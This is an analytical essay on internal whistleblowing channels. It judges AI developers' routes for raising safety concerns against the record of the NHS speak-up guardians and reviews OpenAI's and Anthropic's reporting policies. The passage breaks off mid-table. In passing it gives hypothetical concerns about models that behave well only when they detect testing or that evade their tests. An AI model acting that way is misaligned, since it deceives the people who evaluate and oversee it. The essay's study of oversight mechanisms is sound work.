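# Internal escalation channels for safety concerns at AI developers, judged by the record of the NHS speak-up guardians

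## The NHS guardian system and why it bears on AI developers

An internal escalation channel is a defined route for taking a concern beyond the normal management line to someone with authority to act. Organisations need one because the people closest to the work often see a danger first, while those who could act on it hear late or not at all. For example, a nurse may know that the night shift is understaffed when the board has seen only average staffing figures. Similarly, an engineer may know that her team cut a safety test short when the executive who approves the release has seen only a one-line summary.

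The largest documented attempt to deal with this comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). Since 2016 there have been Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in its trusts, the organisations with their own boards that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. A guardian is a person inside a healthcare organisation who receives workers' concerns in confidence and makes sure someone answers them. Guardians had handled about 190,000 cases by September 2025, according to the *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) from the National Guardian's Office. The office, which had no statutory powers, trained and guided the guardians until it closed in June 2026.

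Companies that train advanced AI models face a similar problem. An employee may have an alignment concern, meaning a worry that a model may pursue aims or behave in ways its developers did not intend, or that the tests for this are inadequate. The concern does no good until it reaches a decision-maker, a person or body able to delay, change or stop the model's training, internal use or release. The guardians' ten-year record provides uneven evidence about what helps concerns reach decision-makers.

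### How the guardians came about

The guardian scheme grew out of a scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which ran Stafford Hospital. In the late 2000s, patients there suffered neglect so serious that it led to a public inquiry chaired by the barrister Sir Robert Francis. The government's *Freedom to Speak up consultation* acknowledged that other wards and weaker institutions had also failed to confront their problems, and the Health Secretary asked Francis for a second, wider review of how the NHS treats staff who raise concerns.

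That review, *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015), found that across the recent failures, leaders had not known about problems, or how large they were, when frontline staff had. Staff stayed silent mainly because they feared what speaking up would do to them and their careers, and because they thought nobody would act.

The evidence was broad, though partly self-selected. More than 600 individuals and 43 organisations wrote to Francis, over 19,500 people answered surveys, and the review team met about 300 more. Most of those who wrote reported a bad experience, and the review had no remit to judge individual cases. Francis was persuaded by how alike the accounts were. People described raising a serious matter and then facing disciplinary action, with little effort made to investigate the matter itself. Employers objected that some staff raise concerns to head off action over their own poor performance.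 Francis accepted that this may happen, but replied that a safety concern can be valid whatever the motive.

Staff may also stay silent because they no longer notice that anything is wrong. In a later study, *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018) interviewed 51 senior people in and around the NHS, some of whom described isolated units where this had happened. One described a small community hospital that had few complaints and had been "completely off our radar". An escalation channel doesn't help in such units because staff have no concerns to report.

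Francis did not expect the law alone to protect workers who speak up. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 gives a worker who makes a protected disclosure (a report that it is unlawful to punish someone for making) the right not to suffer detriment. Detriment is harm at work that follows from speaking up, which company policies in the United States call retaliation. It ranges from exclusion and stalled careers to dismissal. *Freedom to Speak Up data collection*, a guide from NHS England, the body that oversees the service nationally, includes bad shifts and a move off the team among its examples. The Act offers a remedy only after the harm, through an employment tribunal, and Francis judged that by then it is too often too late to mean much.

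So the review turned to a role that a few trusts had already created, under titles such as "cultural ambassador" or "patient safety ombudsman". Francis wanted one title across the NHS, so that staff who changed employer would know whom to look for. The holder needed recognised independence, authority to speak to anyone inside or outside the trust, expertise in handling concerns, the persistence to make sure safety issues were dealt with, and dedicated time for the role.

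Francis strongly encouraged trusts to appoint guardians but left the decision to their boards. He rejected an independent body with powers to review staff concerns because he thought it would take responsibility away from trusts and add delay and bureaucracy. He proposed instead a national officer who would advise and challenge, the post that became the National Guardian.

The NHS reversed the first choice but kept the second. The NHS Standard Contract, which sets the terms on which public bodies buy care, now requires providers to appoint a guardian. NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract General Conditions (Full Length)* (2026) require every provider to have at least one guardian in post at all times and to show that person's name and job title on its website. They also forbid any employment contract or settlement agreement that would stop staff from speaking up about the quality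 or safety of care. Because these duties are in the contract, they apply to private hospitals that treat NHS patients under it as well as to trusts.

The National Guardian's Office counted about 200 guardians in 2017, all in trusts. On 6 March 2026 it had 1,519 on its register, serving 820 organisations, and only 417 worked in NHS trusts. Another 385 were with independent providers, 285 in primary care such as general practice, and 162 in hospices. (The report that gives these 2026 figures also mentions "thousands of organisations", but only the 820 is based on a count.) Turnover is high. Over the year the office took 304 guardians off the register because they had left the role or let their training lapse, and 456 new ones finished their initial training.

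In a later paper, Martin et al. could find no obvious precedent for the guardian role in any country or industry. The NHS record is therefore valuable, but it is hard to interpret because there is no similar scheme to compare it with.

### One concern, from contact to closure

A nurse on a surgical ward might notice that the new infusion pumps accept a tenfold overdose without a warning, and her ward manager might tell her that the pumps have passed their checks. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up policy for the NHS* (2022), which every provider of NHS care must adopt as a minimum, sets out what she can do next.

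**Contact.** Under the policy, line managers are expected to settle most concerns in conversation. If that fails or feels unsafe, the nurse can call, write to or ask to meet a more senior manager, the patient safety team, human resources, a director responsible for speaking up, or the guardian. The policy describes the guardian as the person for those who feel unable to use the other routes. Contractors, students, volunteers and former workers have the same options.

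**Confidentiality.** She then chooses who may know her name. If she speaks openly, the guardian can tell anyone involved in the response who she is. If she speaks confidentially, the guardian knows her name but keeps it from others unless she consents or, according to the data guide, the law requires disclosure. If she stays anonymous, nobody knows her name, so nobody can ask her which pump and which drug were involved or tell her what happened. The guardian confirms with her exactly what she agrees to share.

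**Passing it on.** The guardian passes the concern about the pumps to the medical director rather than testing them. Under the NHS staff guidance *Freedom to speak up*, a complaint about a colleague's conduct usually goes to that person's line manager or to human resources, and a clinical matter to a medical director or into a patient safety investigation. The organisation then decides whether to respond with a discussion among managers, mediation, an existing safety process or a fresh investigation. An investigator must be trained and "suitably independent", which can mean someone from another department or from outside the organisation.

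The policy sets no fixed deadline for this. It says that the concern will be concluded within a "reasonable timescale" and that the nurse will be told what that is. Francis had also declined to set deadlines, because concerns differ so much. But NIHR Evidence's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds* reports that guardians could be more effective if trusts had clear policies on who should respond to a concern and by when.

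While the medical director considers the pumps, the guardian keeps in touch with the nurse and presses for a reply. The National Guardian's Office's *Being a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian* describes the core of the job as ensuring that people who speak up are thanked, that the organisation responds to the issue, and that they are told what it did. The office's *Recruitment framework* also requires guardians to log every case. If the nurse tells the guardian that she has been given worse shifts since speaking up, the guardian logs that as a separate case of detriment.

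**Feedback.** Wherever possible, the organisation shares the outcome and any full investigation report with the person who raised the concern. It may withhold the report, or even the outcome, to protect other people's confidentiality.

The policy has no test for when a case is finished and names nobody who must agree to close it. A nurse who is dissatisfied with the answer can go to the senior lead for speaking up or to the non-executive director who covers it on the trust's board. She can also go outside the trust to NHS England or the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. If she does none of these, the matter goes no further. The policy guarantees the trust's most senior leaders only a report on themes, at least once a year, so they may never learn of the specific concern about the pumps.

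### The limits of the role

A guardian cannot investigate a concern, order a remedy or stop anything. Somerset NHS Foundation Trust's *Freedom to Speak Up* says to staff that guardians take no part in investigations or complaints, and the national policy gives them no power over the result. The pumps stay in use until the medical director or someone else with the authority withdraws them.

The guardian can take a concern up to the chief executive, and outside the organisation if necessary, and has the standing to keep asking about it. There is a case for giving the guardian no further powers. Managers remain responsible for safety and cannot treat it as the guardian's business, and a guardian who issues no verdicts can act as what Francis called an "honest broker" between the person who raised the concern and the people who must deal with it. But this arrangement is weak when the chief executive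 does not want to hear about problems. One of the leaders whom Martin and colleagues interviewed recalled a former chief executive who told a member of staff not to bring a problem to the table. Access to such a person is of very little use, and the guardian can then only go over the chief executive's head, to the board or to a regulator.

### Hospitals and AI developers

Conditions at AI developers are similar to those that led the NHS to create the guardians. Both depend on expert staff, and the person who notices a fault often understands it better than the executive who must decide what to do about it. In both, a junior employee may have to tell a senior colleague that the colleague's work is unsafe. Insiders also see the harm first, because outsiders are not on the ward at night and cannot inspect unreleased models.

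People who receive bad news also face similar pressure in the NHS and at AI companies, though from different sources. *Freedom to Speak Up* says that almost everything the NHS does carries political weight, which creates intense pressure to stress its achievements, sometimes at the expense of admitting problems. At an AI company the pressure comes from release dates, rivals and investors. Francis also noted that the NHS can act as a monopoly when it shuts someone out of work. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher with a reputation for making trouble has few other places to do the same job, although she can use her skills to earn a living elsewhere more easily than a nurse can.

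The comparison is weaker in other respects, including size and secrecy. The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust has a workforce of more than 17,000, so many people there could have made a complaint about a common type of pump. At an AI developer, a concern about one training run may point straight to the five people who have seen the results. A guardian's promise to withhold a name protects very little when the report itself identifies its author. Secrecy also restricts who can receive a concern, since someone without permission to know about an unreleased model cannot properly hear a concern about it.

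Unlike the NHS, AI developers commonly pay staff partly in equity, so their employees' savings rise and fall with the company's value. The nurse loses no pay if her trust withdraws the pumps, but a researcher whose report delays a release may cost herself and her colleagues a lot of money. Anyone inside the company who receives the report probably holds equity too. The NHS's experience offers almost no guidance on this problem.

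AI researchers also have no professional regulator. Doctors and nurses answer to bodies such as the General Medical Council, and the NHS contract expressly protects their freedom to speak to those bodies as their professional obligations require. A nurse can therefore say she had a duty to report, rather than appear disloyal, and can take the matter outside the trust. However, the Francis review recognised that an employer might refer a member of staff to the regulator in retaliation. Machine-learning engineers have no licence to lose, so they do not face that risk, but they also have no regulator to turn to.

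The most important difference between hospital dangers and alignment concerns is probably how easily they can be checked. Hospital staff can often test a pump, count the nurses on a shift or read the charts, though some dangers are harder to spot, as the case of the unmonitored community hospital shows. Some alignment concerns are just as easy to check, such as a logged action that a model should not have taken or a planned test that never took place. But many are predictions. A researcher may suspect that a model behaves well only because it can tell when it is being tested, or that a minor fault will grow with the next round of training. Competent colleagues can study the same evidence and disagree, and no harm has yet occurred that would settle the question.

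The guardian system works on the assumption that once a concern reaches the right expert, the facts will largely settle it. When the concern is about a disputed prediction, that expert may be the person whose judgement the researcher is questioning. The reply "We looked at this and we disagree" would then fulfil all of the guardian's duties, because the researcher would have been thanked, answered and given feedback. The release could go ahead even though only the people she doubted had considered her concern.

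## What case numbers and staff surveys show

The number of cases is a weak guide to whether the system works, because a guardian can fulfil every duty and the danger can still remain. Other evidence comes from the NHS's annual staff survey, people who used a guardian, and research on trends in openness. It shows that many workers use guardians and that NHS staff have become less confident that anyone will act on a concern. We can't tell from this evidence how staff would feel if guardians had never existed.

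### Rising case numbers

Guardians send figures on their cases to the National Guardian's Office every quarter. The final annual report from the National Guardian's Office gives these totals:

| Year | Cases | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | +73% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | +32% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | +26% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 0% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | +24% |
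| 2023/24 | 32,167 | +28% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | +19% |
| 2025/26, April to September only | 18,113 | 0% on the same months of 2024 |

Cases rose more than fivefold in seven years and then levelled off. The office changed its records system in April 2025, which may have changed how guardians count cases, so the number of cases could have risen or fallen since then without the figures showing it.

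Officials took the 2024/25 rise in cases as a sign of trust. The health minister wrote in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) that it showed the network's "continuing and growing value". Charlie Cassell, the office's director of operations and strategy, drew a similar conclusion in its news release *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025).

More cases could also mean that more is going wrong, or that line managers are getting worse at dealing with it, since guardians are there for workers who feel unable to use other routes.

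The NHS Staff Survey (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that managers got worse. Between 2021 and 2025, while annual cases nearly doubled, the score staff gave their immediate managers for compassionate leadership rose from 6.88 to 7.08 out of ten. The share of staff who had suffered harassment, bullying or abuse from a manager fell from 11.5% to 9.1%. Among staff who had suffered harassment from anyone, the share who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.9% to 54.9%, which suggests that staff became more willing to report it. But the quality of care may well have got worse, since the share of staff who would be happy with their own organisation's care for a friend or relative fell from 67.7% to 62.8%.

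Another explanation for the rise in cases is that the NHS kept adding guardians. There were nearly 600 when cases reached 16,199 in 2019/20, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Record numbers of HCWs speak up about safety concerns*. By July 2024 there were over 1,200, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up guardians recorded* (2024), and a year later there were over 1,300, according to the minister's foreword. Each guardian therefore received an average of about 27 cases in 2019/20, 27 in 2023/24 and 29 in 2024/25. By this rough measure, most of the growth in cases since 2019/20 tracks the number of guardians. However, many of the newer guardians work in hospices and other small organisations that probably produce few cases. If so, the load on guardians in trusts must have grown. Separating the two effects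 would require following only the trusts that had a guardian throughout.

The trust that officials saw in the figures may also be trust in guardians rather than in the organisations that employ them. In its 2025 release, the National Guardian's Office reported record case numbers and positive views of the guardian role, but declining confidence that organisations would address concerns. A worker who trusts the guardian but not management has good reason to take a concern to the guardian.

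### The action gap

The NHS has surveyed its staff every year since 2003. Between September and November 2025 it invited over 1.5 million people to take part, and 766,285 did, a response rate of 49%. The national results use the 751,088 replies from staff at England's 206 trusts, weighted to correct for differences in trust size and occupational mix.

Four of the survey questions are about speaking up. Staff say whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, and whether they are confident that the organisation would address them. They then answer two similar questions about anything that concerns them.

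The action gap is the difference between the share of staff who feel safe raising a concern and the share who expect the organisation to act on it. The table gives the NHS Staff Survey results for each year, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel secure raising unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
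| Confident the organisation would address it | 59.5% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| **Action gap, clinical (points)** | 15.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| Feel safe speaking up about anything | 62.1% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| **Action gap, any concern (points)** | 12.3 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
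| Raising concerns sub-score (out of 10) | 6.54 | 6.44 | 6.46 | 6.45 | 6.37 |

The sub-score, which combines the four questions, reached a five-year low in 2025. With this many replies, random error on a national percentage is about a tenth of a point, so chance does not explain the latest falls.

The National Guardian's Office described the action gap as "widening". This gap, between the share of staff who feel safe raising concerns and the share who expect action, grew slightly between 2024 and 2025 but has hardly changed over five years, as both shares have fallen. The office's annual report also overstated the gap by giving the share who felt safe raising any concern in 2025 as 61.5%, which matches the 2022 figure. The correct figure is 60.3%, as Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* confirms.

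The gap between the percentage of staff who feel safe speaking up and the percentage who expect action can mislead readers who don't see both figures. In a trust where only 40% of staff felt safe and 38% expected action, the gap would be two points, but the trust would be in a much worse state than average.

At least 15.6% of respondents, or about one in six, feel safe raising a clinical concern but lack confidence that the organisation would act on it. That is the difference between the 71.1% who feel safe and the 55.5% who expect action. The true share is higher if some of those who expect action fear what will happen to them for raising the concern.

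Staff confidence in speaking up rose in the guardians' early years. The trade magazine HSJ reported that the share of staff who felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice was nearly five percentage points higher in 2021 than in 2017. Most of that gain has since been lost. Cases rose during both the improvement and the decline, so case numbers can't replace staff surveys as a measure of confidence.

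The survey also has gaps in its coverage. According to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure staffing levels wellbeing and engagement*, everyone in post on 1 September 2025 was eligible, including people under suspension, except those who worked for subcontractors or had been on very long sick leave. People who had already resigned or lost their jobs after speaking up were also excluded. Half of the eligible staff did not respond.

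The confidence questions also measure what staff expect, which may differ from what their employers do. The charity Patient Safety Learning noted that 39% of respondents did not agree that they get feedback about changes made after reported errors. Some trusts may be fixing problems without telling anyone. Staff would lose confidence whether a trust fixed problems silently or failed to fix them, but the silence would be much easier to remedy.

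### What the feedback from users can prove

Guardians also ask the people who came to them whether they would speak up again. They received 5,304 responses between April and September 2025, of which 3,929 (74.1%) were "yes". The National Guardian's Office said this showed "sustained confidence" in the process.

But there were 18,113 cases in those six months. If each response belongs to one case, 12,809 cases have no response, and the true figure depends on what those people would have said:

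- If all of them would have said no, the share who would speak up again is 3,929 out of 18,113, or about 22%.
- If all of them would have said yes, it is 16,738 out of 18,113, or about 92%.

Treating responses and cases as one group is an approximation, because one person can bring several cases and feedback can arrive months after a case began. The users who gave no feedback are unlikely to all say yes or all say no, but even the moderate assumption that half would say yes changes the overall figure to 57%.

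The bias could go in either direction. Someone who gave up on the process in anger may ignore the request for feedback, and so may someone whose problem was solved months ago. Guardians also have no easy way to request feedback on anonymous reports, which make up about one case in eight.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data* reports that 80% of 9,369 responses were positive in 2024/25. The fall to 74.1% could mean that people's experiences got worse, or that different people answered, since responses rose from about 25 to 29 per hundred cases when the new records system came in. A higher response rate would help more than a longer questionnaire. Asking whether the problem was fixed would also help, because a nurse may be willing to speak up again out of duty even though nothing happened the first time.

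### Why there is no clean comparison

The government introduced guardians in every trust, so researchers can't measure what guardians achieved by comparing trusts that had them with similar trusts that did not. It could have introduced them in a randomly chosen group of trusts first and in the rest two years later, which would have given researchers a control group for those two years.

Without a comparison group, researchers have to compare the periods before and after a change. In *Openness in the NHS*, McCarthy, Dawson and Martin (2020) did this for the whole set of reforms that followed the Stafford scandal. They took questions about openness from the NHS Staff Survey for 2007 to 2017 and from two national patient surveys, averaged the answers for each trust, and tested whether the trend changed after 2013, when the Francis inquiry reported.

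The clearest improvement was in staff ratings of the fairness and effectiveness of incident-reporting procedures. On a scale from one to five, these ratings rose by 0.02 points a year before 2013 and 0.06 points a year afterwards. Staff also reported better communication with senior managers and more chances to contribute to improvements, but neither trend became significantly steeper. In acute hospitals, inpatients' sense of involvement in decisions rose at twice its earlier rate. Community mental health patients' sense of being listened to had improved slightly for several years but fell each year after 2013, though the statistical models for that survey fitted the data poorly.

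The study is useful evidence that openness was improving in much of the NHS. It is very weak evidence about guardians, because the guardian system began in 2016 and the staff data end in 2017. McCarthy and colleagues state clearly that they cannot show what caused the improvement. A major reorganisation of the NHS took effect in April 2013, and in the following years the government also introduced a duty of candour, new inspection arrangements and changes to the investigation of serious incidents. Response rates to all three surveys also fell over the period. McCarthy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that efforts to improve openness "are having a positive impact", which is a stronger claim than a study without a control group can support.

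Comparing trusts with strong and weak guardian arrangements would not solve the problem either. A board that pays for a full-time guardian may already listen to its staff, which would make guardians look more effective than they are. Or it may have appointed one because the trust was in trouble, which would make guardians look less effective.

Results from ambulance trusts show how hard it is to identify why staff feel safer speaking up. The share of their staff who feel safe speaking up about anything rose from 51.4% in 2021 to 54.5% in 2025, while it fell in every other type of trust. The National Guardian's Office, which had reviewed speaking up in the ambulance service, credited improvement work across the sector. But the share of ambulance staff who said their manager works with them to understand problems also rose over those years, from 55.5% to 64.6%, so better line management could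 explain the whole rise in feeling safe to speak up.

### What company hotlines add

Research on American companies has helped to settle whether a large number of reports is a bad sign, a question the NHS data leave open. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise accounting concerns, and most hire an outside firm to run it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest of these firms.

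Companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the effect on lawsuits. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no sign that heavier use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

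If the number of reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. The authors conclude that all companies have problems, and that a high number of reports means managers hear about them early enough to act. This is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and stay out of court for other reasons. The finding that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less is consistent with this second explanation. The study is therefore good evidence against treating a rise in reports as bad news, but weaker evidence that a hotline itself prevents harm.

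Accounting concerns were the reason the law required hotlines, but they made up only 0.7% of all reports to general-purpose hotlines. Human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9%. An AI developer that relies on its ordinary ethics hotline for alignment concerns might receive just as few of them.

One company's hotline can be busy while another's in the same industry is broken, and companies often don't know which kind they have. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested hotlines by sending nearly 250 companies four invented inquiries about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10% did not reply within a reasonable time.

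*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, explains that outsiders can't usually see how a company resolves an allegation. Soltes therefore asked companies for guidance on conduct that was about to happen or might continue, which invited a substantive reply. Most companies asked for more detail before giving an opinion. But when the inquiry concerned bribery, companies likely to have weak internal controls, according to a statistical model, tended to reply that it was fine to go ahead and asked nothing further.

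Soltes also warns that a hotline can work well while the company fails to investigate the reports properly. He cites the security company ADT, whose forensic audit manager described more than seven calls over two years, none properly investigated, about what turned out to be a single fraud. The fraud cost the company over $100,000, and the manager estimated that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. A failure of this kind would show up in the NHS staff survey as low confidence that the organisation will act, even though the number of calls would look like a success.

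### Surveys of AI staff

AI developers publish nothing comparable to the NHS Staff Survey. Outsiders can grade the companies' published policies, but they cannot tell from a policy whether staff trust it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, is running a survey with Coventry University that is open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It covers what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, how the company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. The core part takes five minutes, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

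The results, when they come, will need careful reading because respondents will have chosen to take part and nobody will know how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. To keep out impostors without identifying anyone, the organisers plan to ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer and to monitor data on how people complete the survey. The same web page promises "no metadata collection", and a cautious employee may notice the inconsistency. AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so the survey may reveal more about the industry as a whole than about whether any one company's channel works.

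Companies can make this kind of research difficult. AIWI told Transformer that an AI company it did not name sent it a cease-and-desist letter after it ran a campaign asking the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). For now, developers are in by far the best position to collect good data.

### What an AI developer could measure

A developer with a few thousand employees would have few cases to count. In 2024/25, guardians handled about 25 cases for every 1,000 staff invited to the NHS staff survey. This overstates the rate, because some of the cases came from organisations outside the survey. At that rate, a company of 3,000 would have about 75 cases a year. If 17% of them concerned safety, the same share as NHS cases involving patient safety, the company would have about 13 safety cases a year.

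Percentages are unreliable with numbers this small. If three of twelve safety reports changed a decision, the rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 57%. A board should therefore read a short account of every serious case and use the figures mainly to spot cases that need explaining.

One useful figure is the time from the first report until a decision-maker records a ruling on it. Thanking the reporter or assigning an investigator should not stop the clock. The company should include open cases, because leaving them out makes the average look better if the hardest cases never close. It should also record whether the ruling came before the training run or release in question, since a ruling after three weeks is too late if the model was released after two.

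The company could also record how many reports led it to change a decision, for example to add a test, restrict a model's internal use or postpone a release. It should not set a target for this figure, because some concerns are mistaken and managers under pressure could count trivial edits as changes. But if none of thirty serious reports over several years had changed anything, the board would have good reason to ask whether the channel can influence decisions. When people disagree about how a model will behave, it would help to write down what each side expects and return to the case once there is more evidence.

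To find out whether reporting damages careers, the company could compare each reporter's position after a year with that of colleagues who had the same grade and similar performance ratings before the report. The comparison should cover pay, promotion, access to important projects and whether the person still works there. Someone outside the reporter's management line would have to do this, or the check could expose a confidential reporter. It must include people who have left, whom a staff survey misses. Public cases can't replace this comparison, because the people in them are unlikely to be typical of those who use an internal channel. AIWI, for example, followed six named whistleblowers and found that one still worked at the company where they had raised concerns, while another had won in court but could not find a job.

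Staff trust is the easiest thing to measure, because the NHS questions need little adaptation. Companies could ask employees whether they would feel safe raising a concern about an unsafe model or an inadequate test, and whether they expect the company to act on it. The results should be broken down by team, since a company-wide figure of 80% could hide a group of twenty evaluators where most are afraid to speak. In a team of eight, though, one changed answer moves the result by more than twelve points, and colleagues may guess who gave it. Companies could combine small teams' results over two or three surveys.

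The company should also look at concerns that staff took outside it. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. For each, a developer would want to know whether anyone had raised the matter internally first. If so, the channel received the concern but the response failed; if not, staff either did not know about the channel or did not trust it. Soltes cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 83% of people who took allegations to the commission's whistleblower programme had already raised them internally.

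Finally, a developer could send test reports through its own channel, as Soltes did from outside. An auditor working for the board might submit an invented concern twice a year and record whether it arrived, who saw it and how long it took to reach a decision-maker. Staff should know that tests take place, and the auditor should never accuse a real person in an invented concern. The tests would catch dead links and inboxes that nobody checks, with little effort.

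A harder version would test the quality of the investigation. The auditor could plant a known flaw in a copy of an evaluation, report a vague suspicion about it, and see whether the reviewers find the flaw or just reassure the reporter. Many real cases would be harder still, because nobody knows in advance the right answer to a disputed alignment concern.

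## The reporting routes AI developers have now

Before a company can measure or test a reporting route, its staff need to know who reads a report, what they do with it and how long they take. Among the leading AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that answer some of these questions. The others keep any policies they have private, and a few may have none. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of these companies to have a route, whether or not they publish it.

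### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much. Those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the AI risks the signatories feared came from legal activity.

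Their central demand, which appears in AIWI's *AI Companies*, was a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, support open criticism by staff, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

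In July 2024, insiders alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such disclosures, and that October it became the first major AI developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, according to Transformer.

### OpenAI's separate processes for misconduct and safety

The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns and contractors. OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns", and handles the two very differently.

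Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. Staff can report it to their manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal team or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports that, by OpenAI's (2026) account, has been open day and night since April 2024. The steps are fairly clear:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
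2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, usually in Compliance, employee relations or security.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then settles the outcome with the appropriate manager.
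5. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
6. After some kinds of case, such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact that person 30 to 45 days after closing it to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

The board's Audit Committee may also hear of serious allegations.

OpenAI defines an AI Safety Concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in alignment work, new risks from new capabilities, and failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it tests for severe risks and guards against them. Almost any alignment concern would fit this definition.

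OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in the normal course of research and product launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. But anyone who is unsure how to do that, feels uncomfortable or thinks the issue needs more attention can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then works with subject experts to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information.

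After its review, Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling. Otherwise, it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises on model risk inside the company), or the Safety and Security Committee (which oversees safety for the board). OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

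So Compliance checks how OpenAI reached a decision and leaves others to judge whether a model is dangerous. This makes some sense, because compliance officers can't judge whether a model is hiding its aims, and a channel that reopened every technical disagreement would end up doing management's job. NHS guardians don't judge the merits of a concern either. But disputed predictions expose the same weakness in Compliance as in the guardians. If a researcher complains that the right people saw all the evidence and misread it, Compliance can close her case without anyone looking at the evidence again.

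She also has no stated right to insist on escalation. The policy gives no criteria for when a concern should go to the board committee beyond the words "as appropriate". OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that board members are among the people who can receive reports. The policy's lists of recipients do not include them.

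The deadlines for handling misconduct reports, such as acknowledging a report of a colleague's false expenses within two business days, do not apply to safety concerns. Someone who reports that a model due for release next week is evading its tests has no date by which to expect an acknowledgement, an update or a decision. The later check for retaliation also applies only to misconduct reports, although retaliating against someone who raised a safety concern would itself be misconduct.

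Some reports could fit either process. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. If two engineers report that a team skipped the same required test, the report alleging that the team did it on purpose could lead to a formal investigation, while the other might get only a review. This rewards people for accusing their colleagues, which most would rather avoid. Giving serious safety concerns the same deadlines as misconduct reports would be an easy fix.

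Staff can go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline, including for reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". When the Future of Life Institute asked about disclosure to outside parties, including journalists, OpenAI answered that it fully protects such disclosure, but the policy promises protection only for disclosure to official bodies. The policy's appendix for the European Union says that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances.

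### Anthropic's route for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. It covers suspected non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees those rules.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December version of Anthropic's reporting policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and revised the reporting policy to match. It released the revised reporting policy to staff that month and to the public on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The governance section of Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling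 Policy* contains further commitments about how the company handles reports.

| | December 2025 | After the 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipient | Responsible Scaling Officer | A choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer |
| Report about the officer | Goes to Anthropic's president | At least one recipient is a board member |
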